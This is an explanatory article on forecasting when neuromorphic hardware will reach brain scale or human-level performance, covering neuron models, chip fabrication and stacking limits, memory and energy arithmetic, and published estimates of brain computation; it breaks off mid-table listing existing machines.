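# Forecasting brain-scale and human-level neuromorphic computing: timelines and fabrication limits

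## What neuromorphic computers are and which event is being forecast

Neuromorphic computers have circuits that imitate the neurons and synapses of a brain. *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a 2025 review in Nature by Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, traces their growth from a silicon retina with 2,500 artificial neurons to SpiNNaker2, a system whose makers announced 5.2 billion. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. Forecasters want to know when a neuromorphic computer will match that number. Many also want to know when one will think as well as a person, which is a separate event with a different date.

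### From the nerve cell to the chip

A neuron is a cell that collects electrical signals from other neurons. When their combined effect crosses a threshold, it fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, which travels along an output fibre to other cells. The spike reaches each cell at a junction called a synapse, whose strength sets how far the spike pushes that cell towards or away from its own threshold. The brain learns largely by changing these strengths. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* (September 2026), gives two reasons why the brain uses so little energy. It uses energy only where something happens, and the strength of a synapse both stores memory and takes part in the calculation, so the brain never has to fetch data from elsewhere.

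Engineers usually reduce the neuron to a short equation. In the common "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, a voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I

where I is the current arriving through the synapses, R is a resistance, V₀ is the resting voltage and τ is the time, typically some milliseconds, over which the cell forgets its input. When V reaches the threshold, the model emits a spike and V drops back. A network of such units is a spiking neural network. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, used this model for all 86 billion of their simulated neurons. Real neurons do a good deal more, so a data sheet that lists a million neurons refers to a million copies of this equation or one like it.

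An ordinary computer keeps its memory apart from its processor, and every calculation moves data between the two. Computer scientists call this the von Neumann bottleneck. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip behind most current AI, has the same separation but compensates with thousands of arithmetic units that process large, dense tables of numbers at once.

A neuromorphic chip has many small cores, each with its own memory. IBM's TrueNorth, unveiled in 2014, has a million neurons and 256 million synapses and runs on 65 milliwatts, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026). Its neurons are divided among about 4,000 cores, with 256 in each. When a neuron's voltage crosses its threshold, the neuron spikes, and its core sends out a small packet that holds little more than an address. The core at that address looks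 up the relevant synapses in its own memory and adjusts the voltages of the neurons they feed. Processing one spike at one synapse is called a synaptic operation, the usual unit of neuromorphic speed. The chip performs no synaptic operation for a synapse that receives no spike, which engineers call event-driven computing.

The saving therefore depends on most neurons staying silent most of the time. If most neurons fired most of the time, the packets would overload the chip and a GPU would do the job better. Kudithipudi and colleagues concede that none of these features is magical and that engineers could arrive at the same optimisations starting from conventional designs. The boundary between neuromorphic and conventional chips is already blurred. For example, they leave IBM's NorthPole chip off their timeline because, although its design borrows from the brain, neurons are not its basic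 units.

Hardware families differ in what plays the part of V and of the synapse:

- Digital chips, such as TrueNorth, SpiNNaker2 and Intel's Loihi 2, calculate the neuron equation in ordinary binary logic.
- Mixed-signal chips, such as Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS-2, let a real voltage in a small analog circuit follow the equation, and send the spikes digitally.
- Memristive chips store each synaptic strength as the conductance G of a tiny device where two wires cross; with voltages Vᵢ on the rows, each column collects the current Σ GᵢVᵢ, so the memory itself does the multiplying and adding.
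- Photonic chips carry the pulses as light, and *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) reports laboratory devices that spike billions of times a second.
- Superconducting chips pass very short pulses through circuits that lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero.

Katti and colleagues place the digital designs closest to the market. Memristive arrays are further off because their conductances vary from device to device and the new materials are hard to fit into standard chip production.

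### Mead's argument of 1990

The term "neuromorphic" goes back to Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology. His 1990 paper *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* begins by comparing the energy use of microprocessors and the brain. A microprocessor of the time did about 10 million operations a second on one watt, or 10⁻⁷ joules per operation. Mead estimated that the brain handles about 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second on a few watts, or roughly 10⁻¹⁶ joules each, a billion times less. He expected smaller transistors to reduce the gap by a factor of 100 before reaching physical limits, at which point a digital machine would still need 10 megawatts to match one brain.

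Mead then examined where the energy went. Switching a single transistor took only about a millionth of the energy used by a digital operation. Charging the wires between transistors accounted for a factor of 100 of the difference, and using about 10,000 transistors for each operation accounted for the remaining factor of 10,000. He proposed keeping signals local and using the physics of a transistor to do the mathematics directly, since its current rises exponentially with voltage, much as the current through a nerve membrane does. He called machines built this way "neuromorphic systems". His group's retina chips used about 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, roughly 10,000 times less than digital chips and 100,000 times more than the brain.

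Mead's diagnosis has held up better than his forecast. He predicted that digital chips would not get below about 10⁻⁹ joules per operation. Katti and colleagues list NVIDIA's H100, a digital GPU, at 5.65 trillion operations per joule, or about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules each, which is thousands of times below that limit. The comparison favors the GPU because its operations are low-precision, but no reasonable adjustment for that closes the gap. The error is a reason for caution about any argument today that neuromorphic chips must win because digital chips are about to reach a limit, since the field's founding paper made the same argument and set the limit far too high.

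### Two meanings of "neuromorphic"

People have never used "neuromorphic" for just one thing. Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, recalls that the first issue of the journal Neural Computation, in 1989, already contained two separate lines of work. Some researchers wrote neural networks as programs for general-purpose computers, work that became today's AI industry, while others built specialized silicon chips. Jung, Kalcher and colleagues (2023), in *Neuromorphic Computing*, cover both in one overview, with "neuromorphic-style computing on traditional hardware" in one part and neuromorphic chips and photonic systems in another.

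The phrase "neuromorphic AI" appears often in older forecasts of machine intelligence, where it mostly refers to software. This software would be modeled on a partial understanding of the brain, perhaps as a by-product of attempts to copy a whole brain, and would run on any available computer. A date for neuromorphic AI in that sense gives no information about neuromorphic hardware. If the forecaster would still claim success with the same program running on GPUs, the forecast was about software.

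A simulation of a neuromorphic computer can also be mistaken for the computer itself. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a run in which an IBM supercomputer simulated 256 million TrueNorth cores, with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, 388 times slower than real time. The design was neuromorphic and the neuron count was close to a brain's, but the hardware was a conventional supercomputer. Counting that run as a neuromorphic machine would make the field look years ahead of where it was.

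### Wafers, chips, layers and yield

Whether neuromorphic hardware can reach the size of a brain depends a good deal on how factories make chips. Production starts with a wafer, a polished disc sliced from a single crystal of silicon. Machines print a pattern on it with light, etch away some material, deposit more, and add impurities that change how the silicon conducts. ASML, which makes the printing machines, says a complete chip takes 100 or more repetitions of these steps. A saw then cuts the wafer into rectangular chips, also called dies. One wafer can hold anywhere from tens to hundreds of thousands of them, according to KLA's *Chip Manufacturing 101*.

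"Layer" can mean either the pattern added in one printing step or a complete sheet of circuitry. An ordinary flat chip has a hundred patterned layers but only one layer of transistors, at the bottom, with wiring above. When engineers talk about stacking layers, they mean complete sheets, so a stack of eight has eight sheets of transistors or memory cells.

Yield is the share of chips that work. Cafiero (2025), in *Chip fabrication*, notes that even a tiny flaw can make a die unusable, so yield falls as chips get bigger. In the simplest model, where flaws land at random with density D, a chip of area A escapes them all with probability

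Y = e^(−DA)

Suppose there is, on average, one fatal flaw per 10 square centimetres. A chip of 1 square centimetre then has a 90% chance of working, and one of 8 square centimetres, about the size of an H100, has a 45% chance. A circuit that filled a whole 300-millimetre wafer, about 700 square centimetres, would essentially never work. Designers therefore split large systems into small "chiplets", as Gourdoumanis, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multi-Partner Project*.

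Mead had already questioned in 1990 why manufacturers cut a wafer into chips and then wire the chips back together on a circuit board. Using the whole wafer as one system is called wafer-scale integration. He blamed its early failures on digital chips, because a single defect could disable one and several hundred together gave off more than 100 watts. He thought adaptive analog circuits would avoid both problems, since they would learn to ignore a few failed components per square centimetre and would give off only a few hundred milliwatts per wafer. The yield formula above assumes that any defect makes a chip unusable, so it underestimates the yield of a neural network that tolerates defects, but only if the design keeps a fault in one neuron from spreading to shared wiring or power lines.

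### Three ways to build upward

Stacked chips can connect across their whole surface rather than only along their edges, so the number of links grows with area instead of perimeter, as *Exploring the Efficiency of 3D-Stacked AI Chip Architecture for LLM Inference* (2026) points out. Stacking could also reduce the energy that neuromorphic computers spend moving data. Katti and colleagues estimate that this energy grows with roughly the cube of system size in a conventional layout, with the square when memory tiles are spread among the neurons, and with about the power of 1.5 when memory is stacked, provided that sparse spiking keeps the stack from overheating. Doubling the system's size would then multiply the energy by about 2.8 with stacked memory, compared with 8 in a conventional layout.

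The oldest of the three methods uses through-silicon vias (TSVs). The factory finishes each chip separately, makes copper-filled channels through its silicon, and joins the chips with small metal bumps. *Cross-Layer Design of Vector-Symbolic Computing* (2025) gives a typical spacing between vias of 20 to 40 micrometres, or 10 micrometres for advanced designs.

Hybrid bonding eliminates the bumps. *The promise of wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding*, from the Belgian chip research centre imec, describes the steps. The factory takes two finished wafers, etches small cavities into their insulating surfaces, fills these with copper, and polishes until the surface is extremely flat and the copper lies a few nanometres below it. It then aligns the wafers and brings them into contact at the centre, at room temperature. The surfaces stick together, and the contact spreads outward to the rim. Heating then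 fuses insulator to insulator and copper to copper. Makers of image sensors and flash memory already do this with pads about 1 micrometre apart. imec has demonstrated 400-nanometre spacing, but estimates that volume production at that spacing needs alignment to better than 100 nanometres.

Hybrid bonding gives its densest links when two circuits meet face to face. Each wafer has only one face, so a third wafer has to attach to the back of one of the first two, and Gourdoumanis and colleagues note that face-to-back stacking requires TSVs. A high link density for one bonded pair is therefore a poor guide to the density of a stack of twenty.

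In monolithic 3D, the factory makes each new layer of transistors directly on top of the last, on the same wafer, instead of joining finished pieces. The vertical wires can be as fine as the printing allows, down to a spacing of 100 nanometres in *Cross-Layer Design of Vector-Symbolic Computing*. The difficulty is heat. Making ordinary silicon transistors takes a step at about 1,000°C, but anything above about 400°C damages the circuits underneath, according to *Optimization and Benchmarking of Monolithically Stackable Gain Cell Memory for Last-Level Cache* (2025). Upper layers therefore need other materials, or lasers that heat only the top. Penn Engineering's *Scientists and U.S. Foundry Achieve 3D Chip Breakthrough to Accelerate AI* (2025) reports the first such chip from a commercial factory to show clear performance gains. In hardware tests, it outperformed comparable flat chips by about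 four times. The same announcement also gives a twelvefold gain, which comes from simulations of taller versions that nobody has yet made.

| Method | Spacing of vertical links | Links per mm² at that spacing |
|---|---|---|
| TSV | 20–40 µm, at best 10 µm | about 600–2,500, at best 10,000 |
| Hybrid bonding | 1–3 µm, 0.4 µm in the laboratory | about 110,000–1 million, 6 million in the laboratory |
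| Monolithic 3D | down to 0.1 µm | up to 100 million |

The last column is one divided by the square of the spacing, which is an upper limit on connection density. *Optimization and Benchmarking of Monolithically Stackable Gain Cell Memory for Last-Level Cache* puts the density of monolithic links at 24 times that of TSVs, while the table implies ten thousand times or more. Designers can also combine the methods. *M3D-FLOW* (2026) proposes a monolithic stack of DRAM, the dense working memory of computers, attached by hybrid bonding to a separate logic chip.

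### Four milestones and how to check them

"Matching the brain" can refer to at least four events. The least demanding is a brain-scale count, which requires a machine with about as many neurons and synapses as a human brain, whatever its speed, size or power use. To verify this, an outsider needs a documented run of a single network with about 86 billion neurons and, on a common estimate, 100 trillion synapses, each with its own stored strength.

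Each part of that criterion rules out a shortcut. Lu and colleagues assigned 69 billion of their 86 billion neurons to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and gave each of those an average of 100 inputs, against 1,000 for a neuron in the cortex. A builder who reports only the number of neurons can therefore reach most of the total with neurons that have few inputs. The clause about stored strengths addresses another shortcut, which is to recalculate synapses when a spike needs them instead of storing them. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer, using software that can do this. It saves a lot of memory, but a synapse recreated from a fixed rule cannot hold anything it has learned unless the machine also stores the change.

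By a simple count, the event has already happened on conventional hardware, so a forecast question that omits the words "on neuromorphic hardware" has already been resolved.

Real-time brain scale also requires the machine to run at least as fast as biology. Its real-time factor, the seconds of computing needed to simulate one second of brain activity, must be 1 or less. The forecasting question must also specify an average firing rate, because more spikes require more computing. Lu and colleagues needed 65 seconds per simulated second when their neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second. Speed and firing rate can both be checked within an hour using a clock and a log of spikes.

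To count as compact brain scale, the machine must do all this within power and volume limits that the forecaster sets near the brain's. The brain uses about 20 watts and fills a little over a litre. Limits of 200 watts and 15 litres, roughly ten times the brain's figures, would be usable. The observer should measure power at the wall socket and include the cooling, the memory and any helper computer in both totals, because builders tend to quote figures for the chip alone.

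A human-level neuromorphic system is neuromorphic hardware that performs the range of cognitive tasks people can perform. To check whether a system qualifies, independent examiners choose a broad set of tasks in advance, including some that require learning a new skill on the spot, and give the same tasks to a sample of people. The neuromorphic chips must perform the tasks, with conventional processors handling only input and output. The forecasting question should also specify where training may take place. Katti and colleagues report that most neuromorphic chips run models that engineers have trained on GPUs, and forbidding this would make the event much harder to achieve.

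The simulation by Lu and colleagues shows that a system can achieve one of these events and still be far from the others. It has as many neurons as the human brain and 47.8 trillion synapses, about half the usual estimate for the brain, so it passes a lenient brain-scale count if we ignore the kind of hardware. But it runs at least 65 times slower than real time, and it isn't compact, since it uses 3,503 computer nodes with 14,012 GPUs. Its main cognitive result was helping to predict how pleasant one of the researchers found a series of pictures. The researchers fed it signals derived from that person's own brain scans, and the predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.575.

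Brain-scale count, real-time brain scale and compact brain scale are progressively stricter, and a machine that meets one also meets the looser ones. So for any given year, the probability of compact brain scale cannot exceed that of real-time brain scale, which cannot exceed that of a brain-scale count. Forecasters who give dates for several of them can use this rule to catch some of their own mistakes. The human-level system is not part of this ordering. A machine could have as many neurons as a brain and still not perform at human level, and Kudithipudi and colleagues acknowledge that current understanding of the brain is limited. A much smaller machine might also pass the examination with methods that owe little to biology.

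AI on conventional chips already matches or exceeds people on many cognitive tasks, and its progress does not depend on neuromorphic hardware. A human-level neuromorphic system could therefore arrive years after human-level AI, or never, if nobody sees a reason to move a working system onto neuromorphic chips.

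## How much memory, speed and power a brain-scale machine needs

Simple arithmetic gives the memory, speed and power a brain-scale machine needs, but the inputs are uncertain. Nobody has counted all the synapses in a human brain, and estimates of its average firing rate differ by a factor of ten or more.

### The brain's own figures

The neuron count is the most reliable input. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites a 2009 study that found 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons in the adult male brain and about as many cells of other types. Synapses are harder to count because they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, are visible only under an electron microscope, and start to decay soon after death. Most estimates put 1,000 to 10,000 synapses on each neuron, for a total of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

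Firing rates are even less certain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed an average near that. Recordings from living brains usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second, and even these rates may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex almost never fire.

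The brain's energy supply limits firing rates more tightly. Lennie calculated in 2003 how much energy each spike uses and concluded that neurons in the cortex can sustain an average of about 0.16 spikes a second, or 0.94 if he assumed low values for every uncertain energy use. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1. Lennie's figure covers only the cortex, so 1 spike a second is a reasonable round number for the whole brain, and 10 is possible but unlikely. Both firing rates in the simulation by Lu and colleagues were higher than a real brain could sustain, based on Lennie's figures.

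The grey matter of the cortex uses about 3 of the brain's roughly 20 watts, according to Katti and colleagues. Communication uses about 1.67 of those 3 watts, computation uses only 0.05, and most of the rest goes to changing synapses.

### Memory

The memory M is the number of synapses S times the bits b needed for each:

M = S × b

With 10¹⁴ synapses at 30 bits each, the memory M is 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 375 terabytes. With 10¹⁵ synapses, it is 3.75 petabytes. Storing a four-byte voltage for each of the 86 billion neurons adds only about a third of a terabyte.

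Most of the 30 bits store an address. The strength of a synapse takes only a few bits. Carlsmith collects estimates from 0.25 to 5 bits, including one by Bartol and colleagues of at least 4.7 bits, which corresponds to about 26 distinguishable strengths. But the machine must also record which neurons the synapse connects, and identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits. In a 2007 estimate, Fiala gave each synapse a 48-bit identity number, two 36-bit neuron addresses and 8 bits for its state. Of these 128 bits, 120 identify the synapse, and storing 10¹⁴ synapses this way takes 1.6 petabytes.

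A machine can use less memory than that by storing all of a neuron's outgoing synapses together, so that it records the source address only once. It doesn't need to store the order of the targets either. For a neuron with k targets chosen at random from N neurons, the minimum is about log₂(eN/k) bits per target, or 28 bits when k is 1,160 and N is 86 billion. Real neurons connect largely to their neighbours, so a shorter address is often enough. For example, 24 bits can identify any one of 16.8 million nearby neurons, which leaves 6 of the 30 bits for the synapse's strength.

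A memristive crossbar needs no addresses, because the position of a device identifies the two neurons whose wires cross there. However, it needs a device for every possible pair of neurons. A crossbar for the whole brain would have 7 × 10²¹ crossings, and with 10¹⁴ synapses only about one in 74 million would be in use. Crossbars therefore suit small groups of densely connected neurons, and the links between groups still need addresses.

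Learning can add to the memory needed. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe a common rule that strengthens a synapse when its input spike arrives tens of milliseconds before the neuron fires and weakens it when the order is reversed. A chip can follow this rule by storing recent spike times for each neuron, which takes little memory. Rules that track a chemical variable at every synapse need much more, and one extra 32-bit variable per synapse would double the 375 terabytes.

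El Capitan, a conventional American supercomputer, already has more than 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for even the higher figure. Fitting this much memory into the volume of a brain is much harder. Storing 375 terabytes in 1.2 litres requires 2.5 gigabits per cubic millimetre, or 0.2 gigabits if the limit is 15 litres.

### Speed and energy

The number of synaptic operations per second, R, is the number of synapses times the mean firing rate f. Dividing the power P by R gives the energy E available for each operation:

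R = S × f  and  E = P / R

The energies are small enough to need femtojoules (fJ), each 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

| Synapses | Mean spikes per second | Memory at 30 bits | Synaptic operations per second | Energy per operation at 20 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 375 terabytes | 10¹³ | 2,000 fJ |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 | 375 terabytes | 10¹⁴ | 200 fJ |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 3.75 petabytes | 10¹⁵ | 20 fJ |
| 10¹⁵ | 10 | 3.75 petabytes | 10¹⁶ | 2 fJ |

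The two middle rows are the most useful and give a target of 20 to 200 fJ per operation. The bottom row is the least plausible because a spike that reaches more synapses uses more energy, so a brain with 10¹⁵ synapses could sustain fewer spikes. A machine allowed 200 watts instead of 20 would have ten times as much energy for each operation.

Mead's 1990 estimate of 10¹⁶ events a second matches the bottom row. Carlsmith notes that it seems to contain a mistake, since Mead started from 10¹⁶ synapses that each receive ten pulses a second, which gives 10¹⁷. Both totals now look too high. Mead's figure of 10⁻¹⁶ joules per event was therefore 200 to 2,000 times stricter than a target of 20 to 200 fJ, so chips need to improve less than he thought.

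Katti and colleagues list TrueNorth at 400 billion synaptic operations per joule, or 2,500 fJ each, which is about 12 to 125 times the target. They also put the practical floor for standard chip technology at around 100 fJ per operation. At that floor, a 20-watt machine could have 10¹⁴ synapses but would not be able to have 10¹⁵. But their table lists Loihi 2 at 15 trillion operations per joule, or 67 fJ each, so the floor can't be very firm. An "operation" there may also be a single multiplication or addition, whereas a synaptic operation includes fetching the synapse from memory and delivering the spike.

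Energy per operation is also an incomplete test, because most chips use power even when idle. A synapse that receives one spike a second is idle nearly all the time. A budget of 20 watts spread over 10¹⁴ synapses gives each one 0.2 picowatts (trillionths of a watt) for both spikes and idle time. TrueNorth uses about 250 picowatts per synapse at its listed speed, while handling some 100 spikes per synapse each second. It would use less at the brain's firing rate, but never less than its leakage power.

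S × f leaves out the computing that the neurons themselves need. Researchers usually count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. By Carlsmith's figures, an integrate-and-fire neuron takes 5 to 13 FLOP per simulated millisecond, so 86 billion of them need roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP a second (FLOP/s), as much as the synapses need. A chip can avoid most of this work by updating a neuron only when a spike arrives, or by using an analog circuit that follows the neuron's equation.

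For conventional machines, moving data is harder than doing arithmetic. At one spike per neuron per second, the machine reads the equivalent of its whole memory every second, in small scattered pieces. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. They identify memory capacity and those links as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

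### How much detail a neuron needs

Integrate-and-fire neurons are detailed enough for a machine to count as brain-scale, since that threshold is a matter of definition. How much detail a human-level neuromorphic system needs is an open scientific question, and the answer changes the hardware requirement by many orders of magnitude.

Point neurons are at the simple end, adding up their inputs as though every synapse were in the same place. Carlsmith allows 1 FLOP for each spike at each synapse, to add the synapse's strength to the neuron's voltage, and up to 100 to include details such as how the current rises and fades. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The method of simulation can affect the estimate as much as the biology does. A program that updates all 10¹⁴ synapses every tenth of a millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, performs 10¹⁸ updates a second. That is 10,000 times as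 many as an event-driven machine performs if each neuron spikes once a second.

Real neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, branching fibres that can do some computing themselves. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes human cells in which a dendrite responds when either of two input pathways is active, but not when both are. This is the "exclusive or" function, which a single point neuron cannot compute. *Dendrites and Efficiency* reports that in 2003 Poirazi and Mel found a two-layer network was enough to predict the firing of a detailed model neuron. The hidden layer represented the dendrites and the output layer the cell body. According to Carlsmith, the two-layer network explained 94% of the variance, compared with 82% for a single layer.

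Detail of that kind may add little computation. Carlsmith reports an argument from Dario Amodei, then one of his technical advisers, that a dendrite is a tree, so it can't have more branch points than inputs. Suppose a point neuron adds 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. Grouping the inputs into ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, raises the total to only 1,120. Even with a branch for every input, the total grows only about 11 times. But the argument assumes that both neurons process every input at every time step. An event-driven machine avoids most of that work, so if it had to recalculate 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond, whether or not inputs arrived, its computation could rise 100 or 1,000 times.

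### Fitting a deep network to one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They fed random spike trains into the simulated cell's dendrites and recorded its voltage and output spikes at every millisecond. An artificial network then received the same input spikes and had to predict the output. They used the size of the network needed as the measure of the neuron's complexity.

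The researchers began with an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, which a network with a single hidden unit reproduced almost perfectly. Every ordinary fully connected network they tried failed to reproduce the pyramidal cell, but a temporal convolutional network, which applies learned filters to a sliding window of recent input, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels. It explained 94.6% of the variance in voltage, and its spike predictions scored 0.9911 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The final version of the paper, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the requirement as five to eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, published by the researchers' own centre in Jerusalem, equates this to 600 to 900 point neurons for each real one.

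Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors. These are channels at the synapse whose current depends on the local voltage, so nearby synapses can amplify one another. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units did just as well.

Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network needs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, to model one neuron. A whole brain of 10¹¹ neurons would therefore need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times his central estimate of 10¹⁵.

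That figure is almost certainly too high. Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound, since a better search might find a smaller one. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) presents a smaller one, a unit with slowly fading internal memories that needs a few thousand parameters instead of millions to match the spikes of the same type of model cell. If each of 5,000 parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the brain total falls to about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Both totals also treat all 10¹¹ neurons as large pyramidal cells, although most are small cerebellar cells with few inputs.

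The network's size is also a flawed measure of useful computation, because something can be hard to predict without being able to do much. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict. Beniaguev and colleagues propose testing useful computation directly by teaching a living pyramidal neuron a task such as classifying handwritten digits. Another approach is to build networks of both kinds and compare them. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) does this with the newer unit, varying the number of memories inside each neuron separately from the number of neurons.

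The experiment does show that an integrate-and-fire unit is a poor copy of the best available model of a pyramidal cell. A machine with 86 billion such units could therefore be able to compute much less than a brain. The difference may be larger for human cells, since models of one human cell type can produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in the rat.

The extra detail would affect speed much more than memory. According to Beniaguev and colleagues, learning changes only the input layer of the network that imitates a neuron, and the deeper layers stay fixed because they represent the physics of the cell. All cells of one type could in principle share one copy of those layers, although a neuromorphic chip that keeps memory beside every core would need many copies.

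### Published estimates

The widest published range comes from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. They estimated the computing power needed for each level of detail, from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for the random behaviour of single molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues quote the range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, with storage between 5 × 10¹⁵ and 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits. The lower storage figure is 625 terabytes, close to the result of the memory formula. Most participants at a workshop that Sandberg and Bostrom polled expected the necessary detail to lie between a spiking network, at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a model of the cell's chemistry, at 10²⁵, though people who attend such a workshop are not a neutral sample.

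Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. Besides counting spikes at synapses, he considered scaling up from a part of the brain that does something machines can already do. Hans Moravec used this approach in 1988, estimating the retina at 10⁹ calculations a second and the whole brain at 10¹⁴. Another method compares how much information brains and computers move. The research group AI Impacts used it to estimate 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that there is an under 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

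Physics gives some support for an upper limit. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and Sandberg calculated in 2016 that 20 watts can power at most about 2 × 10²² erasures a second. A simulation that needs 10⁴³ operations a second would use nearly all of them to model chemistry that can't be processing information in that sense. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, but it is a good reason to give little weight to the molecular estimates.

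| What the machine computes | FLOP/s | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes at synapses, 1 to 100 FLOP each | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | Carlsmith |
| Spiking network | 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Seven-layer network for every neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | Carlsmith, from Beniaguev and colleagues |
| Chemistry of the cell | 10²⁵ | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | Sandberg and Bostrom |

In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the hardware needed to simulate a human brain with either point neurons or neurons that each have five electrical compartments. They found that either version would need a large cluster, but no more computing than the biggest AI data centres can provide. An event-driven version would need orders of magnitude less. Both versions leave out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust whole groups of neurons) and long-term changes to synapses,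 so neither could form new memories.

The 2025 assessment still describes hardware requirements as radically uncertain, because nobody knows which biological details matter. Its summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), names a shortage of experimental data as the main obstacle to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Rabaey goes further in *Of Brains and Computers* (2022) and calls educated statements about brain-computer equivalence premature.

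### Whether cognition needs the whole brain

All these estimates describe what would be enough to work the way the brain does. Carlsmith compares making them to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross the river but not the fewest needed. There are several reasons to expect the minimum for cognition to be much lower. Most neurons are in the cerebellum, many others seldom fire, and Rabaey points out that the brain's main functions have always been to regulate the body and keep the animal alive.

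Small circuits also show how much biology a machine can sometimes skip. In one of the locust's collision-avoidance neurons, the dendrites appear to calculate a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, which a computer can do directly. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce a steady rhythm, and simulations of a three-cell version produced much the same rhythm with very different synapse strengths.

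AI on conventional chips now matches people on many cognitive tasks, which gives more direct evidence of how much memory is needed. Katti and colleagues put GPT-4, released in 2023, at over 1 trillion parameters, about a hundredth of the lower synapse count. The comparison is loose, since a model can use the same parameter many times a second while a synapse may go seconds without a spike. Still, it suggests that a machine can make up for smaller size with greater speed, and that 10¹⁴ stored strengths are probably not a minimum for most cognitive work.

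The simple estimates may be too low because they omit the diffusing chemicals and direct electrical junctions through which neurons also communicate, as well as glia, which may take part in processing. In one set of recordings, dendrites produced 5 to 10 times as many spikes as the cell bodies, so counting only the output spikes could miss most of the activity. Simple models may also look better than they are, because the circuits researchers have explained so far could be the easy ones.

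Supporters of greater detail often cite the worm *C. elegans*. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's review nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. This is good evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough, but weak evidence for needing a bigger computer. A modern GPU can easily run a model of 302 neurons, but researchers don't know enough about how each cell behaves.

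Training is a stronger reason to expect a higher requirement. Carlsmith notes that the image-recognition network ResNet-152 takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. A human-level neuromorphic system that had to learn on its own chips would need enough capacity for training as well as for use. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second has performed about 6 × 10²³ by the age of 20. A machine of the same speed that learned as efficiently as a person would also need 20 years, and one that learned less efficiently would need longer or have to run faster than the brain.

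## Measuring today's machines and extrapolating their growth

Darwin Monkey, a computer that Zhejiang University in China unveiled in August 2025, has over 2 billion artificial neurons, about a fortieth of the number in a human brain. A growth curve extended from machines like this one can reach the human brain's 86 billion neurons anywhere from the early 2030s to the 2050s. The date depends heavily on the starting figures, which mean different things for different machines.

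### Announced, installed and demonstrated figures

An announced figure describes a machine that a builder plans or offers for sale, an installed figure is the capacity of an existing machine, and a demonstrated figure comes from a documented run of a network of the stated size. This table lists capacity, as headlines usually do.

| Machine | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Chips | Power | Speed relative to biology | Status |
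|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-1 | 2010 (design) | 3.9 million | – | – | – | thousands of times faster, by design | installed |
| TrueNorth, largest system | 2014 (chip) | 67 million | 16 billion | 64 | 4 W, chips only | 1, by design | installed |
| SpiNNaker | 2019 | 1 billion | in external memory | about 56,000 | 100 kW | 1, by design | installed |
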